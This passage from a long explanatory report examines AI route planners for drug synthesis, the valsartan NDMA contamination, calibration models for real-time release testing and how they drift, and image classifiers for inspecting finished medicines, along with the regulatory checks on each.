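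There is much less laboratory evidence. Xie and colleagues tested ReTRACE's plans for two molecules, and chemists made both after changing the plans. In the first plan, an unprotected acid group would have competed for a reagent, so the chemists masked it. They also moved a difficult coupling from late in the route to the beginning. The seven steps of the main sequence had yields between 52 and 89 per cent, which multiply to about 6 per cent overall. That is enough to prove that the molecule can be made, but a manufacturer would rarely accept it. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the two companies invented and confirmed a new process "near-autonomously" in 31 days, but this too was a laboratory result.

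There appears to be no public account of an AI-planned route that makes a medicine at factory scale, and good scores on paper cannot substitute for one. *Solvent* (2026), a paper on another LLM planner, lists purification, competing reactions, reproducibility and scale among the factors that decide whether a route works and that a computer cannot fully assess. Scale particularly affects impurities because a large reactor heats and cools more slowly than a flask, which gives side reactions more time.

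### What the plan leaves out

Of 1,250 routes that ReTRACE produced with GPT-5.6 Sol for one benchmark, about 40 per cent failed the audit. In roughly a quarter of the failures, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation. In a third, the atoms were bonded incorrectly, and in another third no known mechanism connected the inputs to the product. Such errors waste money and time, but they are unlikely to harm a patient, because a reaction that doesn't work produces no medicine. The risk to patients comes mainly from routes that produce the medicine along with unwanted by-products.

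Some of the errors that XtalPi's chemists found are closer to the kind that would leave impurities in a medicine. One target molecule had an acid group next to an ether, and every specialised model proposed making the ether last. Under the basic conditions that this reaction needs, the acid would react first and give the wrong product, so the route fails. If the competing reaction were weaker, the route would work but leave perhaps one per cent of the wrong molecule in the product, and a planner that checks only the main product would classify the route as a success.

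The amount of the wrong molecule that forms depends on the solvent, the temperature, the order in which operators add the ingredients and the clean-up afterwards. In many planned routes, these details are missing or added later. Xie and colleagues list the prediction of conditions, yield and selectivity (how strongly a reaction favours the intended product) as a future addition to ReTRACE.

The training data have the same gap. Patents and journals mostly report reactions that worked, so a model trained on them gets few examples of failure. Even the successful reactions are reported incompletely. *CompleteRXN* (Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues, 2026) examined the USPTO dataset, a large collection of reactions from US patents on which many planners train. Only about 4.8 per cent of its reactions are balanced, meaning that every atom that goes in also comes out. The average record is missing 8.9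 atoms, and the most common omission is a by-product, so a model trained on these records learns to treat reactions as having a single product.

Impurities can also carry over from one step of a synthesis to the next. *OPRD-Imp* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 784 impurities that chemists had observed in 229 reactions used to make drugs and their precursors. The typical reaction had three, though that number may be higher than for drug synthesis in general because the researchers searched for papers about impurities. A side reaction in the current step produced 341 of the 784. The other 443, or 57 per cent, came from an earlier step or from impure starting materials and reagents. Of these, 101 had reacted further, and many of the rest were leftover ingredients. A model that examines one step at a time and assumes pure ingredients cannot find most of these impurities.

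A score that favours cheap routes can make this worse. In one ReTRACE example, giving cost more weight moved a six-step route from eighth place to first, although its feasibility score was slightly lower than that of the eight-step route it displaced. Each step can add impurities, so the six-step route may well be better for purity too. But the washing and crystallisation in each step can also remove impurities, and the score does not distinguish steps that add them from steps that remove them.

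The finished ingredient then has to pass its specification, which chemists write for a particular route. They list the impurities they have seen or expect, choose methods that detect them and set a limit for each. Unlisted impurities usually fall under a general limit, often 0.10 per cent. If the manufacturer changes the route but keeps the specification, the laboratory continues to test for the old route's impurities. An ingredient containing a new impurity can then pass because the method cannot detect the impurity, or because the amount is below the general limit, which is far too high for a potent poison. This can happen whether a person or a language model drafted the specification.

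### Valsartan, 2011 to 2018

The closest precedent, which did not involve AI, is a process change at Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied valsartan to companies making blood-pressure tablets for Europe and the United States. Huahai approved a new valsartan process in November 2011. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the aims were to improve the process, increase yield and lower costs.

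The change affected how Huahai made the tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom in the valsartan molecule. Huahai replaced tributyltin azide, the reagent that had supplied nitrogen for the ring, with sodium azide, and the yield improved markedly (PharmTech, 2018). Some azide remained after the reaction. Azide is toxic, so workers destroyed the excess with sodium nitrite in acid, a standard treatment.

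The solvent, dimethylformamide, can contain traces of dimethylamine, which manufacturers use to make it, and can also break down into dimethylamine when heated or stored. In acid, sodium nitrite becomes nitrous acid, which reacts with dimethylamine to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a nitrosamine and a probable human carcinogen. The impurity therefore needed both a trace contaminant in the solvent and the sodium nitrite that workers added after the main reaction, and a planner's diagram of the route would normally show neither.

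A score like ReTRACE's would probably have favoured the change, because the reaction worked and gave more product for less money. The greenness term might have counted against dimethylformamide, which solvent guides generally rate as hazardous, but only for the solvent's own toxicity. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have published such a test.

Huahai's routine tests did not detect NDMA, the EMA reported in 2018. The small amounts explain much of this. In 6,833 batches that Huahai tested after the discovery, NDMA averaged 60.13 parts per million (ppm), with a maximum of 240.1 ppm, according to the EMA's *Assessment report* (2019). The worst batch therefore contained 0.024 per cent NDMA, about a quarter of a general limit of 0.10 per cent.

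The limit for NDMA itself is much lower. Regulators start from experiments in which about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day gave tumours to half the rats. Dividing by 50,000 scales a risk of one in two down to one in 100,000, and multiplying by a body weight of 50 kg gives 96 nanograms a day. The highest daily dose of valsartan is 320 milligrams, so the permitted concentration is

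96 ng ÷ 320 mg = 0.3 ng per mg = 0.3 ppm.

The average Huahai batch exceeded this limit 200-fold. A patient on the highest dose would have taken about 19 micrograms of NDMA a day, compared with the 0.1 to 1 microgram that the EMA estimates people ordinarily get from food, drink, air and water. The EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* estimated an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 5,000 for someone who took that dose every day from July 2012 to July 2018. Multiplying the 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk at the limit by 200, then by six years out of seventy, gives a similar rough figure of 1 in 5,800. The risk to any one patient was small, but valsartan is a common drug that people take for years.

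The low concentrations do not fully excuse the laboratory. Huahai tested for leftover solvents by gas chromatography, which separates the vapours from a sample and plots each as a peak. The charts for its 2012 validation batches already had at least one unidentified peak in the region where NDMA was suspected to appear. Staff told FDA investigators that they had known about such a peak and had considered it noise.

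On 6 June 2018 a customer complained of an unknown peak in the same kind of test, and this time somebody identified it. European authorities learned of the problem that month and opened a formal review on 5 July. Huahai concluded that only one of its valsartan processes was affected. The FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process, which did not use the solvent Huahai had blamed, and faulted the company for not considering shared equipment and reused solvent. The FDA blocked imports from the plant in September 2018, and by the end of January 2019 European authorities had suspended the quality certificates of seven valsartan manufacturers, including Huahai. The FDA's *Closeout Letter Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2021) marked the end of its evaluation of the company's corrections, three years after the warning.

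Whether Huahai should have foreseen NDMA is still arguable. The company told the FDA that doing so "required an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA disagreed, although Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* notes that the agency's own leaders had earlier suggested otherwise. Chemists have long known that this kind of amine reacts with nitrite and acid to form nitrosamines. But Huahai missed the risk, as did several other manufacturers and the regulators who had approved their processes, because they failed to identify which trace chemicals might meet in the same vessel.

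### Can software foresee the impurity?

Some planning software predicts impurities as well as looking for cheap routes. *ASKCOS* (2025) describes an open-source planner with a module for this. The module uses a model that predicts reaction products, and it considers the less likely products too. It also looks for molecules that react more times than intended, join up in pairs or combine with the solvent. A chemist who ran the module on every proposed step would have a useful list of possible impurities before starting laboratory work.

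No good figure exists for how accurate such lists are. The large reaction datasets do not systematically record impurities, which made a rigorous test impossible, so Kim and colleagues built their own collection. Its 784 examples now permit such a test, at least for the kinds of chemistry they cover. False alarms will be harder to measure, because a paper that does not mention an impurity is poor evidence that it was absent. Kim and colleagues also warn that contaminants already present in a starting material or reagent cannot be predicted from the reaction mechanism. The dimethylamine in Huahai's solvent was partly a problem of this sort. A tool would need information about what the solvent contains or turns into, and about what workers add during clean-up.

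Methods for predicting whether a known impurity damages DNA are more mature, and regulators already accept them. The rules are in guideline M7 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. The usual laboratory test is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts mutations, but M7 lets a manufacturer begin with software. Scott, Kruhlak and colleagues at the FDA explain that an impurity can be classified using two complementary models that work from its structure, experimental data, or both. One model applies rules written by experts and the other is statistical. If neither model flags the impurity, the manufacturer can treat it as non-mutagenic without an Ames test. If either does, the manufacturer controls the impurity as a mutagen or tests it. An expert may review the result, especially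 when the models disagree or the molecule is unlike those used to build them.

Used alone, these models make many errors. On 99 chemicals with known Ames results, the free program Toxtree flagged about 81 per cent of the mutagens and classified about 72 per cent of all the chemicals correctly. Two others, VEGA and TEST, correctly cleared about three-quarters of the non-mutagens. If two models each missed 19 per cent of mutagens and their errors were unrelated, fewer than 4 per cent of mutagens would be missed by both. The true figure is probably higher, because developers rely on much the same Ames data and the models' errors overlap. These errors are a reason for expert review, and for an actual Ames test when the answer matters.

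With valsartan, the weak point would have been an incomplete list of impurities to assess, not the software used to assess them. NDMA is a well-known carcinogen, and M7, which dates from 2014, singles out nitrosamines as unusually potent. Any of these programs should flag NDMA at once, but only after someone has entered its structure.

LLMs may help list possible impurities, because they can draw on far more chemistry than any one person remembers. A current model would very likely warn about azide, nitrite and dimethylformamide, because the valsartan contamination was public for years before the model was trained. A correct answer about valsartan is therefore weak evidence that the model would catch the next unexpected impurity. A better test would use impurities that chemists discovered after the model's training ended.

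Planners could also build in the lessons of 2018. The EMA recommended solvents and bases that cannot supply the amines that form nitrosamines, and advised manufacturers to form the tetrazole ring earlier, so that later purification has more chances to remove nitrosamines. Evidence from candesartan, a related drug, supports the advice. Its manufacturers often form the ring early, and none of the batches they reported exceeded the nitrosamine limits. Both recommendations are easy to express as penalties in a route's score. ReTRACE already accepts preferences in ordinary language, so a chemist could ask for such a route today, and the planner might well find a safer process than the one in use.

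### Cheaper routes for generic medicines

Generic manufacturers have the strongest motive to use a planner to cut costs, because they sell the same molecule as their competitors and a cheaper synthesis is one of the few advantages available to them. It is unknown whether any of them sells a medicine made by an AI-planned route. Zhou and colleagues report that hundreds of XtalPi's chemists use SureRoute in their daily work, but do not connect it with any marketed generic. Jishnu, in *India has a huge drug dependency problem*, asks whether AI platforms such as Anthropic's Claude Science could help India depend less on Chinese ingredients in the future, which is not evidence that an AI-planned route is already in production. Companies treat their processes as trade secrets, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

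A regulator would not necessarily know that software had suggested a change to an approved route. The file the manufacturer submits describes the new steps, the solvents, the expected impurities and the results from some batches, but would not normally identify the software. The manufacturer has the same duty whether a person or software suggested the change, so this omission matters less than it may seem. The FDA told Huahai that a manufacturer must evaluate what a change could do to its product and develop methods that can detect new impurities. It also asked for procedures to compare each product's impurities with those in the original submission.

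The file can also leave out the part of the process where the impurity arises. According to the EMA, authorities do not generally assess the risks of recovering and reusing solvent because it is not part of the declared process. During its review, the agency found that recycled solvent had carried nitrosamines into other products. Some valsartan manufacturers sent the agency a flowchart that began with an advanced intermediate, a molecule only a few steps from the finished drug. Many companies that sold candesartan tablets had no risk assessment of their own and passed on what their suppliers had written.

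AI planners may add to this blind spot because they end a route as soon as it reaches something that can be bought, and ReTRACE's larger catalogue contains more than 10 million molecules. Since shorter routes score better on cost, the scoring favours buying an advanced intermediate over making it. The supplier then carries out the earlier steps, and the plan omits the solvents and by-products involved. Regulators do ask manufacturers to justify where the declared route begins, and they can insist on an earlier starting point.

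## Prediction models that replace laboratory tests during production

Once the active ingredient has passed its own tests, the tablet maker has to get the right amount of it into every tablet. Some manufacturers now estimate that amount with a sensor and a calibration model, and can release a batch based on the estimate without waiting for laboratory results. If the powder or the sensor changes, the estimate may be wrong but still look normal.

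### From a spectrum to a drug content

A near-infrared spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths. A Raman spectrometer shines a laser on the sample and measures the small part of the light that comes back at a changed wavelength. Both measurements depend on the chemical bonds in the sample. The signals from the drug, the fillers and any water overlap, so no single wavelength is enough to determine the drug content.

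*A Comparative Evaluation of Sample Selection Algorithms for Multivariate Calibration* (2026) describes a small, typical data set. Researchers bought 500 mg paracetamol tablets from 29 pharmacies in Bamako, Mali, covering 58 batches. They ground 20 tablets from each batch, dissolved some of the powder and measured its paracetamol content by ultraviolet absorption. They then sieved the powder and recorded its near-infrared absorption at 128 wavelengths, giving 58 spectra, each paired with a laboratory value.

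The simplest model of such data is linear:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the predicted drug content, each x is the absorbance at one wavelength, each b is that wavelength's weight, and b₀ is a constant. An invented model with two wavelengths might be ŷ = 30 + 100x₁ − 40x₂. If the absorbances are 0.90 and 0.50, the prediction is 30 + 90 − 20 = 100 per cent of the labelled dose. The negative weight subtracts the part of the signal that comes from the filler.

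With 128 weights and only 58 laboratory values, countless sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, but most would mispredict the drug content of a new tablet. Developers therefore usually use partial least squares (PLS), which combines the wavelengths into a few latent variables and predicts the drug content from those. The model misses useful information if it has too few latent variables and fits noise if it has too many. The EMA's *Guideline on the use of near infrared spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* (2014) warns that the software may also pick up chance correlations, and so requires a test on independent samples.

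Some misleading correlations come from the production process itself. *In-line Raman spectroscopy real-time glucose prediction method* (Thomas, Marks and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that Merck & Co. uses to track glucose while it grows bacteria for a pneumococcal vaccine. The bacteria turn glucose into lactate, so a model could predict glucose fairly well from lactate alone. The developers added glucose at unusual times to break that link. They worked with about a hundred batches and more than five hundred laboratory values, far more than most published studies.

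Developers usually report a model's typical error on new samples as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the laboratory value. The EMA expects the calibrated range to be at least ten times this error. For a range of 75 to 125 per cent of the labelled dose, this rule alone would allow an error of 5 percentage points. A tablet with exactly the labelled dose is only 5 points above a common lower limit of 95 per cent. Manufacturers must also justify the model's accuracy for its intended use.

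A prediction error that is small as a percentage of the powder can be a large percentage of the dose. *Quality by Design and Process Analytical Technology for On-Demand Drug Manufacturing*, a review of 3D-printed medicines, lists a caffeine model with an error of 1.4 percentage points over a range from 0 to 40 per cent caffeine. In a tablet containing 40 per cent drug, that error is 3.5 per cent of the dose. If 5 mg of warfarin made up 2.5 per cent of a tablet, the same error would be more than half the dose. Low-dose medicines therefore need a much more sensitive model, and they are often the ones whose dose matters most.

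A neural network passes the spectrum through several layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them, so the effect of one wavelength can depend on the others. This helps when, for example, moisture distorts the signal more in a fine powder than in a coarse one. However, a neural network needs more data to fit than a simpler model does. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets* (2026) compared five deep learning models with two conventional ones and found that simpler models can remain competitive when the data set is small and new samples resemble the old ones.

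Models pretrained on many other data tables may reduce the number of samples needed. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (Reiter, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) found them promising for small and medium-sized calibration sets, but lists unusual spectra and predictions outside the calibrated range among the practical obstacles.

### Release and control without waiting for the laboratory

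Real-time release testing uses measurements taken during production, in place of some end-product laboratory tests, to decide whether to release a batch. Vertex Pharmaceuticals (2016) showed how this can work for tablets. A Raman measurement confirms that the tablet contains the right drug. Near-infrared readings give the concentration of drug in the powder, and multiplying this by the tablet's weight gives the dose. A model uses granule size, the near-infrared readings and the tablet's weight, thickness and hardness to predict how fast the tablet will dissolve. If a measurement fails its limit, or the process leaves its approved operating range, the line diverts the affected material. These measurements are not designed to detect trace impurities.

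According to *Process Analytical Technology Tools for Monitoring Pharmaceutical Unit Operations*, manufacturers also use readings from the same probe at the tablet press for feedback control. A controller can speed up the drug feeder when the measured drug content is low and slow it down when the content is high.

Frequent measurement finds faults that testing a few tablets can miss. The review *Blend Segregation in Tablets Manufacturing and Its Effect on Drug Content Uniformity* describes an experiment by Karande and colleagues with tablets of chlorpheniramine, an antihistamine. Tablets sampled at intervals through the run passed the US pharmacopoeia's uniformity test, but a near-infrared probe detected that drug content began to rise after 30 minutes. The researchers concluded that dense, drug-coated particles were moving down through the hopper faster than the lighter filler. In a second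 study, a probe detected a similar rise at the end of a run, and the tablets contained more drug but were still acceptable. Neither probe caught a batch that should have failed, but both detected a process fault before it became serious.

Merck's vaccine sensor shows a benefit in routine production. Staff start the next step of the process when glucose falls to a target level. Thomas and colleagues report that 26 commercial batches made with the sensor all moved on within 1 gram per litre of the target, while 13 batches that relied on laboratory samples varied by up to 3 grams per litre either way. The delay in taking and filtering a sample probably explains much of the difference. But if the 26 figures are the sensor's own readings, they would not reveal a constant error in the sensor.

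### How an accurate model becomes inaccurate

Changing excipient suppliers can make a model's predictions less accurate, even if the new filler meets its specification. Light travels further into a coarse powder before it scatters back out, so coarse powder absorbs more light at the same drug content. The Bamako researchers limited this effect by sieving their samples, but a probe in a running press has to measure the powder as it is. Software can rescale each spectrum to reduce the effect, though the EMA cautions that this may introduce false features or remove useful information.

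Humidity can affect the reading because water absorbs near-infrared light strongly. *From optical architectures to actual deployment* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a review of factory sensors by a Chinese tobacco research institute, gives 1.45 and 1.94 micrometres as two moisture-sensitive wavelengths. If damp air raised x₁ by 0.08 in the two-wavelength model above, the reading would rise by 8 points without any change in the drug.

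Zhuo and colleagues also name dirty windows and unsteady lamp voltage as causes of drift. A film of powder stuck to the window is especially misleading, because the probe keeps measuring the film and the steady readings look normal. A replacement probe can respond slightly differently from the old one, and Merck checks its model against a laboratory analyser after each replacement.

In one routine check of three batches, the Merck sensor's overall error was only 0.94 grams per litre, but it read high on the last sample of each batch. In the first batch, it read 1.7 grams per litre when the analyser measured 0.086, which is below the sensor's validated range. A sensor's overall error can therefore be acceptable even when its readings are consistently wrong at one end of the scale.

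Errors in the reference values are harder to notice because the model reproduces them. If the laboratory's results were all 3 per cent too high when developers built the model, its predictions will also be about 3 per cent too high and will agree with the laboratory's results. The EMA says more generally that a near-infrared method can perform no better than its reference method allows.

These errors can be large. *BDSER-InceptionNet* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used data from 655 tablets measured on two near-infrared spectrometers. The researchers built models on spectra from the first instrument and applied them to spectra from the second. The two sets of spectra looked much alike, but the partial least squares model's error rose more than sixfold. Nearly all of the new error was a constant offset, and guessing the average content for every tablet would have been more accurate. An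 ordinary neural network did far better, and the researchers' own network lost no accuracy.

Schini, El Radi and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses*, tried a harder change by applying Raman models from one cell-culture process to another with different cells, nutrients and instrument settings. Several of the researchers work for Merck KGaA (a German company separate from Merck & Co.), which makes the instrument and software they used.

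| Measurement | Error before the change | Error after it | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet drug content, PLS (Chen) | 2.7 | 17.2 | 3.1 to 6.4 |
| Tablet drug content, ordinary neural network (Chen) | 2.2 | 2.9 | not reported |
| Tablet drug content, Chen's own network | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Glucose in cell culture (Schini) | not reported | 49 to 50% | 6 to 9% |
| Glutamine in cell culture (Schini) | not reported | 36 to 57% | 37 to 41% |

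Chen and colleagues give no unit for the tablet errors. Schini and colleagues report errors as percentages of the highest value in each batch, and their corrected figures are for a model adjusted with data from one batch of the new process. Adding data from a second batch reduced the glucose error to 2 per cent.

Glutamine predictions barely improved because the new process contained up to 22.5 millimoles per litre, while the old models' training data went no higher than 8.9. Below about 9, the predictions followed the laboratory values well after two batches of adjustment. In another set of cultures, the uncorrected model predicted a negative amount of glutamine for nearly four days. An operator would know that a negative amount is impossible, but would find it much easier to believe the glucose model, which followed the ups and downs correctly but was off by an average of 2.5 grams per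 litre.

The tablet results may make neural networks look safer than they are. Factories normally preprocess spectra, which might have helped the PLS model, but Chen and colleagues did not. Their network's error for moisture in corn samples rose more than fivefold on a different instrument. *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) found with Raman data that even batches of the same process can differ too much for a model from one to work on another. In that study, a method that limits the model's complexity gave the best predictions for six of nine measurements.

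In Spectroscopy's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (2023), Larry McDermott of Vertex describes the near-infrared models for Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis medicine with three active ingredients. In trial runs, one model flagged samples that the laboratory found to be within specification, because the calibration samples had not covered enough variation. Rebuilding and validating the model took five weeks. When Vertex moved production to a contract manufacturer, it had to add calibration samples from that company's equipment. Two of the three original sets of models had needed updates since production began in 2019, and the third was still performing well. None of these published cases involved a bad medicine reaching a patient.

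### A sensor that reads eight points high

Suppose a sensor reads 8 percentage points too high and tablets must contain 95 to 105 per cent of the labelled dose.

If the factory uses the sensor only for release, a tablet with 90 per cent of the intended dose is measured at 98 per cent and passes. Every batch whose true content is between 87 and 95 per cent is wrongly accepted. But a batch with the correct dose is measured at 108 per cent and fails, so a factory that usually makes good tablets will soon see a series of unexplained rejections, and staff will probably investigate the sensor.

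If the sensor controls the process, that warning disappears. The controller receives a reading of 108 from good powder and slows the drug feeder until the reading is 100. The sensor still reads 8 too high, so the true content is now 92. No alarm sounds because the screen shows 100, but the controller has turned a good batch into a substandard one. It will do the same to every batch until someone corrects the sensor.

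More readings from the same sensor cannot reveal the offset. If individual readings scatter by 3 points, averaging 900 of them reduces the random error to 3/√900, or 0.1 points, but leaves the offset unchanged, so the factory gets a precise but wrong estimate.

A laboratory test can reveal it because the analyst dissolves the tablets, separates the drug from the other ingredients and compares it with a weighed reference standard. Moist powder or a dirty probe window affects none of those steps. If the laboratory's own error is about 1 point, a result near 92 is clearly inconsistent with a reading of 100. The test has to measure average content, however, because a batch with a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 2 would pass the uniformity test, scoring 6.5 + 4.8 = 11.3 on the formula given earlier.

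The laboratory is also an independent check on the sensor only if their errors have different causes. A reference standard that has absorbed moisture contains less drug than its weight suggests, so every sample compared with it seems stronger than it is. If the developers calibrated the sensor against that standard and the laboratory still uses it, both will give the same wrong result.

### Three defences and what gets past them

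Before making a prediction, software can check whether a spectrum resembles those of the calibration samples, commonly using two statistics. One measures how far the sample lies from the centre of the calibration data, which detects an extreme amount of a familiar kind of variation. The other measures the part of the spectrum that the model's latent variables cannot reproduce, which can reveal an unfamiliar ingredient or a damaged probe. The EMA calls it poor scientific practice to run the model on a sample that fails this check. At Vertex, the software suppresses the result and alerts the operator.

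The thresholds are a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. Merck's sensor, for example, gives no prediction if the second statistic exceeds 2.5 times its critical limit or the sample lies outside the region that should contain 99 per cent of normal spectra. An error that resembles ordinary variation can stay within both limits. The check also cannot detect wrong laboratory values, because they do not make the spectrum unusual.

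Scheduled laboratory tests can catch those less noticeable errors if the laboratory is independent, but only after some delay. If a factory tests every twentieth batch, a sensor that starts to drift at a random time will affect about ten batches, on average, before the next test. Vertex runs its models alongside laboratory tests once a year, and also does some extra sampling and continuously monitors trends.

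Ordinary investigations don't catch a bad batch that gets a good near-infrared reading, because they begin only after a bad result. The EMA requires a manufacturer to investigate whenever a reading is out of specification, and the investigation may include the laboratory method.

The third defence is a second sensor that works on a different principle. Vertex uses feeders that continuously weigh the ingredients going into the blend, which gives a separate estimate of the drug content. The feeders have limits of 90 and 110 per cent, while the near-infrared models have warning limits of 95 and 105. The biased controller in the example would set off neither alarm, because the feeders would indicate 92 per cent and the near-infrared sensor 100. Only a comparison of the two readings would show the error. An even simpler check is to weigh the leftover drug. A million 5 mg tablets need 5 kilograms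 of drug, and at 92 per cent of the dose about 400 grams would remain unused.

### The right dose in a poisonous syrup

All three defences can fail if the factory checks only the active ingredient. Suppose a manufacturer checks paracetamol syrup with a sensor calibrated for paracetamol, and somebody has replaced much of the syrup's propylene glycol with diethylene glycol (DEG). If the model relies on wavelengths where the two solvents absorb alike, it may still give the correct paracetamol dose. A laboratory test for paracetamol and the weight of paracetamol added would both confirm that dose without revealing the DEG.

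Of the three checks, the one on the spectrum has the best chance of detecting DEG. The EMA says that a near-infrared method should reject samples with the wrong composition, including the wrong excipients. If nearly half the syrup were DEG, as in Coldrif, its spectrum should look very different from those of the calibration samples at wavelengths where the solvents differ. The check might miss the DEG if it covered only the narrow band used for paracetamol, or if the calibration samples were themselves contaminated, since it would then treat DEG as normal. These are inferences from how the models work, not results from a test on poisoned syrup.

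Near-infrared and Raman instruments can also test the solvent before it is used in syrup, by comparing the spectrum of each drum with a library of known materials. For such identity tests, the EMA asks manufacturers to include samples from all their suppliers and to test the method on chemically similar substances, which for propylene glycol should include DEG. A drum that is mostly DEG would then probably fail. A few tenths of a per cent of DEG could exceed the legal limit of 0.10 per cent but would be hard to detect this way, so the factory would also need the chromatography test described earlier.

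### Who has to approve a changed model

Regulators had rules for these models well before the current interest in AI. Under the EMA's guideline, a manufacturer defines the scope of its near-infrared method, including the instrument, the concentration range, the type of model and the outlier checks. It can make changes within that scope under its ordinary GMP procedures, but has to submit a variation (a formal change to the medicine's authorisation) for changes outside it.

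The EMA's *Defining the Scope of an NIRS Procedure* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of a method for measuring tablets between 75 and 125 per cent of the labelled dose. The manufacturer can replace a lamp, add new samples within that range or tighten an outlier limit without submitting a variation, but must submit one to widen an outlier limit or add a fifth latent variable to a model that has four. This seems sensible, since a manufacturer might otherwise widen the limit just to reduce false alarms.

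The EMA also requires the laboratory method to stay in the authorised specification, even if the factory no longer uses it for routine release. Government laboratories cannot easily repeat a near-infrared measurement that depends on one factory's model, so they need a conventional test. The factory needs one too, because the EMA tells manufacturers to suspend a near-infrared method while they update it. Production can continue during the update if the laboratory can test the batches.

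The US FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) covers how to develop and validate near-infrared methods for small-molecule drugs. The FDA has said that the guidance's validation concepts could also apply to Raman and other process sensors, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA releases guidance for near infrared (NIR) analytical procedures*.

ICH, which also issued the M7 guideline on impurities, introduced the concept of real-time release testing in its guideline Q8. Its guidance classifies models as low, medium or high impact according to how much the product's quality depends on them. A model that replaces the final test of drug content is high impact. *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms*, a 2021 review, explains that changes to high-impact models typically require a regulatory submission, and criticizes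 the lack of common regulatory standards for validating and updating these models. The review expressed hope that Q13, the ICH guideline on continuous manufacturing, would help. ICH adopted Q13 in November 2022.

Most of the detailed guidance still assumes a linear model. In the EMA's worked example, the only alternatives to partial least squares (PLS) are two other linear methods, and the example does not cover a change to a neural network. For identity tests, the 2014 guideline recommends the simplest algorithm that works. That advice is also reasonable for measuring drug content when a factory has only a few dozen samples.

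## Image classifiers that inspect finished products

Inspection of finished units looks for defects visible from the outside, such as a cracked vial, a hair in a syringe or a chipped tablet. Factories have long used cameras for this work, and neural networks are starting to replace the hand-written rules for deciding which units to reject. The networks can reject far fewer good units than those rules do. Proving that they miss fewer defective units is harder, because defects are so rare that few factories have enough examples for a convincing test.

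### Which defects matter

Manufacturers sort visible defects by the harm they could do. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (Mahler, Folzer and colleagues, 2025) defines a critical defect as one that can endanger the patient or suggests that the container is unsterile or unsealed. Examples are a crack in the glass next to the liquid, a missing stopper, and an insect or hair in the product. A major defect, such as a loose synthetic fibre in the liquid, can change the product's use, function or content. A minor defect, such as a fibre on a syringe's needle shield that never touches the drug, does not affect quality.

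Their method multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each normally between 1 and 5. Any defect that threatens sterility gets a severity of 51, which makes it critical however rare or easy to detect it is. The total is 51 × 1 × 2 = 102 for a crack that almost never occurs and that inspectors reliably notice.

Manufacturers disagree about how serious a defect a visible particle is. In an industry survey that Mahler and colleagues cite, five of 13 manufacturers classed every visible particle as critical, five classed every one as major, and three used both categories. The disagreement has practical consequences, because visible particles led to 33 per cent of FDA recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021, according to Gassenbauer's master's thesis from Vienna, *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (2025).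 The evidence on how much such particles harm patients is inconclusive.

The visible defects in tablets are mostly chips, cracks, stains and damaged coatings. A chip removes a little of the dose, but it often matters more as a sign that something is wrong with the press or the powder.

### People and older cameras

In the standard manual method, an inspector looks at each container in bright light for five seconds against a black background and five against a white one. Gassenbauer reports that an inspector has only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a 50-micrometre particle, roughly the width of a fine hair, in a 10 ml vial.

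The industry measures how often people detect each defect, using a procedure named after Julius Knapp. A panel inspects every unit in a test set many times. Units that the panel rejects at least 70 per cent of the time fall in the "reject zone", which in practice defines what counts as visible. To qualify, a machine must reject the units in that zone at least as often, on average, as people do. A particle that inspectors overlook three times in ten can therefore still count as visible, and a machine that matches them may overlook it just as often.

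Manual inspection is also slow. An inspector checks an average of 3.67 units a minute, so it takes 82 inspectors to keep up with one machine that handles 300 a minute. Still, about half of the 172 sites in a 2023 industry survey used manual inspection.

Conventional machines spin each vial, stop it and take a series of photographs. The liquid keeps moving after the glass stops, so anything that changes position between photographs is probably in the liquid. Engineers write rules about the size, brightness and movement of these objects. But bubbles also move, and a reflection can look like a crack. Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen says in Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025) that, by some estimates, such machines reject 20 per cent or more of good units.

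### How a network learns to reject

The usual approach needs photographs of both good and defective units. Mahmood, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets*, started with networks already trained to recognise everyday objects. They then trained each one on 190 photographs of good tablets and 190 of defective ones, plus slightly rotated, flipped or brightened copies. For each photograph, the network calculates the probability that the tablet is defective. The training software compares this with the pharmacists' label, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

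The researchers used a separate set of 60 photographs to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. They chose to reject any tablet with a defect probability of at least 0.40. They set the threshold below 0.50, the obvious choice if both errors were equally bad, because they considered missing a defect worse than wasting a tablet. They used the 200 test photographs only after making these decisions.

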